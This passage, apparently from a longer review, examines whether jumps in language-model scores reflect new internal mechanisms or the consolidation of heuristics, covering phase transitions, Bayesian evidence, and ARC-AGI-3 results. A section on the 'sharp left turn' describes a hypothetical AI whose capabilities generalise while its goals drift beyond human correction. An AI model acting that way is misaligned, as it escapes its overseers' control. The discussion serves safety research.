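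Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic answers could weaken the argument that a jump in scores reveals a new algorithm, but it could not rule one out.

### If a new mechanism explains the jump

Here the network has gained something it lacked before, but the new mechanism may not be general. In Baherwani and colleagues' parity task, for instance, each new attention pattern solved only one of the 16 outputs.

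A general mechanism may also form alongside the heuristics without replacing them. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which Wang and colleagues tracked a complexity measure for each attention head in a small two-layer transformer. The measure reflects roughly how precisely a head's weights must be set to keep the loss low. The heads' values diverged during training. By the end, the network had both high-value heads, which tended to memorise common token sequences, and low-value heads, which tended to follow simple algorithms such as copying or matching brackets.

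It makes sense for memorised phrases and general rules to coexist in a network that predicts text, because a memorised phrase is often a better guide to the next word than a general rule. In modular addition, by contrast, the algorithm gives the right answer in every case, so memorised answers are redundant.

A network may later abandon a general method that has taken over. Barez and colleagues also report experiments on artificial tasks that a network could solve either by learning from the examples in the prompt or by storing the answers in its weights. The network first learned to use the prompt, then went back to stored answers while its training loss was still falling. Learning from the prompt is the more general method because it works for labels the network has never encountered, so this change was the opposite of consolidation. Regularisation affected how long the network kept using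 the general method.

Mechanisms can change their function too. Some induction heads later turn into function-vector heads, which represent the task as a whole. In other cases, the algorithm stays the same but different components take it over. These changes make it harder to test whether one mechanism has replaced another. If the neurons that carried a heuristic at one checkpoint no longer matter at a later one, the heuristic may have disappeared or moved to other neurons. To tell which, researchers would need to search the later checkpoint from scratch.

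Barez and colleagues list three signs that a network contains a discrete, specialised mechanism: a transition during training, a trend across model sizes, and clusters of different outcomes across random seeds. These signs are useful for finding modules, but a network that showed them separately for each of a thousand abilities might have a thousand modules. That would strongly support the mechanism explanation but count against consolidation.

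### Metric thresholds, finite-size transitions and new mechanisms

Zhilin Zhao's book on the theory of deep learning, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), divides apparent jumps into three kinds. A metric threshold turns a smoothly improving score into a pass or fail. A finite-size transition, an idea from physics, is a change that gets sharper as a system gets larger. In mechanism formation, the network's computation changes qualitatively. The first and third kinds correspond to the measurement and mechanism explanations, so the book's main addition is the finite-size transition.

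Let $A_s(\lambda)$ be the average score of a system of size $s$ when some condition of the task or training has the value $\lambda$. Near a critical value $\lambda_c$, a finite-size transition has approximately the form

$$A_s(\lambda) \approx F\left((\lambda - \lambda_c)\, s^{1/\nu}\right),$$

where $F$ is a smooth curve and $\nu$ is a constant. Every finite system changes smoothly, but the range of $\lambda$ over which it changes shrinks as $s^{-1/\nu}$. If $\nu$ is 2, a system 100 times as large has a transition one tenth as wide. In the limit the curve becomes a step.

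One of the toy models in the book is percolation, in which an ability appears once enough of the regularities that a network has learned are connected. A standard result about random networks illustrates how abrupt this can be. Suppose there are very many rules and each links to $c$ others on average, at random. The share $S$ of rules in the largest connected group satisfies

$$S = 1 - e^{-cS}.$$

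| Average links per rule, $c$ | Share of rules in the largest group |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2.0 | 80% |

If percolation explains an ability, the ability would appear quickly because existing heuristics had become linked and begun to work together. The scoring rule would not produce the rise, and no heuristic would become more general as the links accumulated. Calling this consolidation would stretch the term, since every heuristic would still be there and removing one would still affect the cases it handles. Percolation is a proposed explanation, though, and nobody has yet mapped the links between heuristics in a large language model.

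Zhao stresses that the three kinds can overlap. A network might gradually learn several features, combine them in a new circuit, and then be scored on a test that records only passes and failures. Before anyone claims that a mechanism has formed, Zhao wants them to identify a feature or circuit that predicts the ability, show that removing it destroys the ability and patching it back in restores the ability, and provide a simplified mathematical model that predicts the threshold. Induction heads in small models come close to meeting this standard.

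The standard is demanding, but it does not test for consolidation, because a set of narrow rules could pass all four tests on the inputs those rules handle.

### How much a jump should change one's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. What counts is how much more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. Suppose that someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a network has consolidated its heuristics for some task. They expect to see a jump in the score 90% of the time if it has, and 80% of the time if it hasn't. After seeing a jump, their belief should be

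$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.27}{0.83} \approx 0.33.$$

The jump raises the probability of consolidation from 30% to about 33%. These numbers are only illustrative, but an 80% chance of seeing a jump without consolidation is reasonable because scores can jump for many other reasons. These include exact-match scoring, a single skill learned late, a chart with one training run per model size, a newly learned answer format, and a growing set of narrow rules.

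The next table compares the jump with two better kinds of evidence. The percentages are again invented, and each row starts from a belief of 30%.

| Evidence | Chance with consolidation | Chance without it | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score jumps | 90% | 80% | 33% |
| The jump remains under a continuous metric | 60% | 40% | 39% |
| Removing the narrow rules no longer reduces accuracy | 70% | 5% | 86% |

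The 5% in the last row is based on the assumption that researchers have checked for backup copies of the rules, like the redundant attention heads in the copying experiments.

Each jump is weak evidence, and a long published list of them adds less than the same number of independent jumps would. Ten independent jumps, each with the odds in the first row, would raise the belief from 30% to 58%. But many published jumps come from the same few model families and the same two scoring rules, so they are far from independent. Selection also weakens the evidence. If a list includes only abilities that jumped, every ability on it will have jumped whether or not anything consolidated, so its length gives no information about consolidation.

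With the numbers in the first row, a score that does *not* jump would lower the belief from 30% to 18%, a much larger change. This assumes that consolidation produces a jump nine times out of ten. There is reason to doubt that, because a toy model with two attention heads per layer formed a general circuit abruptly while its accuracy improved smoothly.

### From longer training to larger models

The best evidence about general algorithms comes from studying networks as they train, but consolidation is also a claim about scale. Whether evidence from training also applies to scale depends on which part of the claim we are considering.

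The existence of a mechanism probably carries over fairly well from small models to larger ones. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Tigges and colleagues, who compared circuits across checkpoints and model sizes and found that the overall mechanism was consistent, although the components that carried it out varied. If a small model forms a circuit for a task during training, a larger model trained on similar text will plausibly form one too.

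Replacement is harder to transfer because size and training time affect it differently. Longer training with weight decay gives a network more opportunity to discard memorised answers, while a larger network has more room to keep them. This extra room may be why some larger networks did worse on unseen sums than smaller ones in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

Biderman and colleagues mention another result that counts against treating size and training time as interchangeable. Partly trained checkpoints of a model predicted what it would have memorised by the end of training better than smaller, fully trained models did. So a small finished model and a large unfinished one may have stored different things, even if their losses are similar.

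Two models matched on both loss and test score could still use different methods, as the networks that learned the rule and those that learned the shortcut did in question formation.

A direct test would measure how much small and large models with matched losses depend on the same heuristics. The closest existing evidence is Nikankin and colleagues' finding that models did not switch to a new mechanism either during Pythia's training or between the smaller and larger Llama 3 models. For arithmetic, at least, neither the evidence from training time nor the evidence from scale supports consolidation.

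### The whole, its parts and qualitative change

Public statements about emergence often go well beyond single tasks. In May 2023, Rylan Schaeffer told Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that larger models perform better, but that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts." The institute's article *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) also quotes him as saying of artificial general intelligence, "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

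The first statement was fair as a comment on the 2022 charts. But Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored outputs and did not examine how the parts of a network work together, so their results leave open whether those parts combine into something more general. When a model copies text, two attention heads in different layers can do something together that neither could do alone, so the whole does exceed its parts in at least one ordinary sense.

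The second statement needs stronger evidence. A smooth curve drawn after the results are known doesn't show that they could have been predicted, and Schaeffer's later work with other colleagues explained why exam scores are so hard to predict from smaller models. Predicting AGI would also require knowing which measurement to track.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, drew nearly the opposite lesson before the debate over metrics began. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021), he argued that emergence means machine-learning systems can change quickly. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), he defined emergence as qualitative change that results from an increase in quantity. The change doesn't have to be sharp under this definition, and he uses "phase transition" when it is.

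One of his examples is of a gradual change. Machine learning became practical partly because the price of a gigabyte of storage fell from over 100,000 dollars in 1981 to about 9,000 in 1990. He also cites translation from a few examples in the prompt. On one test, GPT-3's BLEU score rose from 5 to 25 between 100 million and 400 million parameters. BLEU can give weak translations very low scores, so some of the steepness may come from the metric. The definition still applies, because a model that can translate from a prompt is useful in a new way even if the ability developed smoothly.

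Steinhardt's forecast is weaker than his definition. He dates four transitions to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and infers that trends will break more and more often. Four chosen events can't establish a rate, and he acknowledges that selection and recency probably affect his list. The first two transitions are also changes in how people built systems. When researchers switched from hand-made translation rules to neural networks, a general method did replace many special-purpose ones, but across the field rather than inside a network.

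Schaeffer and Steinhardt disagree more about what would be surprising than about the curves. Both positions leave open what happens to heuristics, because the qualitative changes Steinhardt describes could come from a general algorithm or from a large enough collection of narrow rules, and Schaeffer's smooth curves are compatible with either.

### The sharp left turn

Some AI safety researchers worry about a much larger form of generalisation, called the "sharp left turn". In this hypothetical scenario, an AI system's capabilities come to work well in many new domains, the methods that had kept its goals acceptable stop working, and people fail to intervene in time. The scenario would be more dangerous if abilities in different domains generalised simultaneously or abruptly, but it requires neither.

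One proposed cause is large-scale consolidation. Training might find a general method of learning that replaces a system's separate heuristics for each domain, and the system would then improve much faster. Another proposal is that many skills might improve steadily while all depending on one the system lacks, such as an accurate understanding of its own situation. Acquiring that skill would make the others much more effective without replacing them. The interacting sub-circuits in the copying experiments are similar, but they show only that such bottlenecks are possible.

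Stanford HAI's article uses "sharp left turn" as another name for a jump on a chart. The post *Sharp Left Turn* objects to readings of this kind. It describes the idea as a claim by some people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, about the dynamics that could produce a system with general capabilities and the wrong goals, rather than an observation that capabilities have so far generalised better than alignment. The claim therefore can't be confirmed by a jump on a benchmark or refuted by rescoring the benchmark.

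Sceptics reply that the dynamics are poorly specified. Much of the case rests on an analogy with humans, whose culture advanced far faster than their genes, and they find it unclear how an AI system would learn so much outside its ordinary training. But language models can already store notes, strategies and code and use them later without changing their weights. This makes learning outside training easier to imagine, though it doesn't explain why the result should be abrupt.

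Another objection is that the idea is hard to test. Its defenders say that good answers to moral questions from current models would be little evidence against it. They concede that this is inconvenient, because sceptics may not be convinced until it is too late, but say that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change their own minds. Research on circuits could contribute to that understanding, but so far it concerns individual skills. Even the four basic operations of arithmetic rely partly on different neurons, which is far from a single general method for everything.

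An AI system whose capabilities generalised widely could be dangerous even if they did so gradually, if people failed to act. Evidence that abilities improve smoothly is therefore much more relevant to how much warning people would have than to whether there is a danger.

### Why scores on ARC-AGI-3 can't settle the question

Recent results on ARC-AGI-3 look like a new instance of emergence. The benchmark is a set of interactive puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* (2026) reports a best score of 0.37% when the benchmark launched in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

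| Model | Score in the standard setup |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The second, third and fourth scores come from Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (2026). Over the same months, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, rose at a fairly steady rate. A combined index, like the average loss, can change steadily even when scores on single tests jump, so the contrast does not by itself show that something special happened in puzzle-solving.

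The scoring rule makes part of the rise steeper. On each level a model completes, its score is

$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{model actions}}\right)^2\right).$$

A model scores 6% on a level if it needs four times as many actions as the human baseline, 25% if it needs twice as many, and 64% if it needs 1.25 times as many. Steady progress in efficiency would therefore make the score climb steeply. Part of the rise must also come from completing more levels, and the overall scores don't separate the two effects.

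A model's score depends as much on the test setup as on the model. In the standard setup, raising only the amount of reasoning from medium to the maximum increased GPT-6 Astra's score from 38.6% to 62.7%. It scored 99.9% in a second setup that preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The same weights produced all three scores, so additional training can't explain the differences.

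Earlier models showed a similar effect. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% with its 38.3% in a setup that OpenAI chose. That is nearly a fivefold gain, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a threefold one, so the two scores may not be directly comparable.

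Training data is another possible cause. Claude Opus 5 was the first model in its line Anthropic developed after the benchmark's format became public. ARC Prize attributes the model's result to stronger reasoning. However, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports much smaller gains on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. When one of these games combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. Practice on similar puzzles would explain that pattern, though Anthropic has not said what caused the improvement.

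A high score can come from a narrow solution. The Decoder's launch report describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6, using software hand-written for the benchmark, scored 97.1% on a game the software suited and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

GPT-6 Astra's result is better evidence of broad ability, because the games in the official test were not public and it did well on most of them. ARC Prize also observed that the model's notes recorded a game's mechanics as logical rules and used an invented shorthand to track its state. This looks like a general procedure for learning new games. But the notes are output, which may not match the internal computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's output, for example, described carrying a 1 when the model had added the numbers another way. Even if Astra follows the procedure in its notes, the network could use a different collection of heuristics for each step.

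Researchers outside the companies can't check this because they don't have the models' weights or intermediate checkpoints. The models in the table also come from three companies and differ in training data and methods as well as size, so the scores don't isolate the effect of scale.
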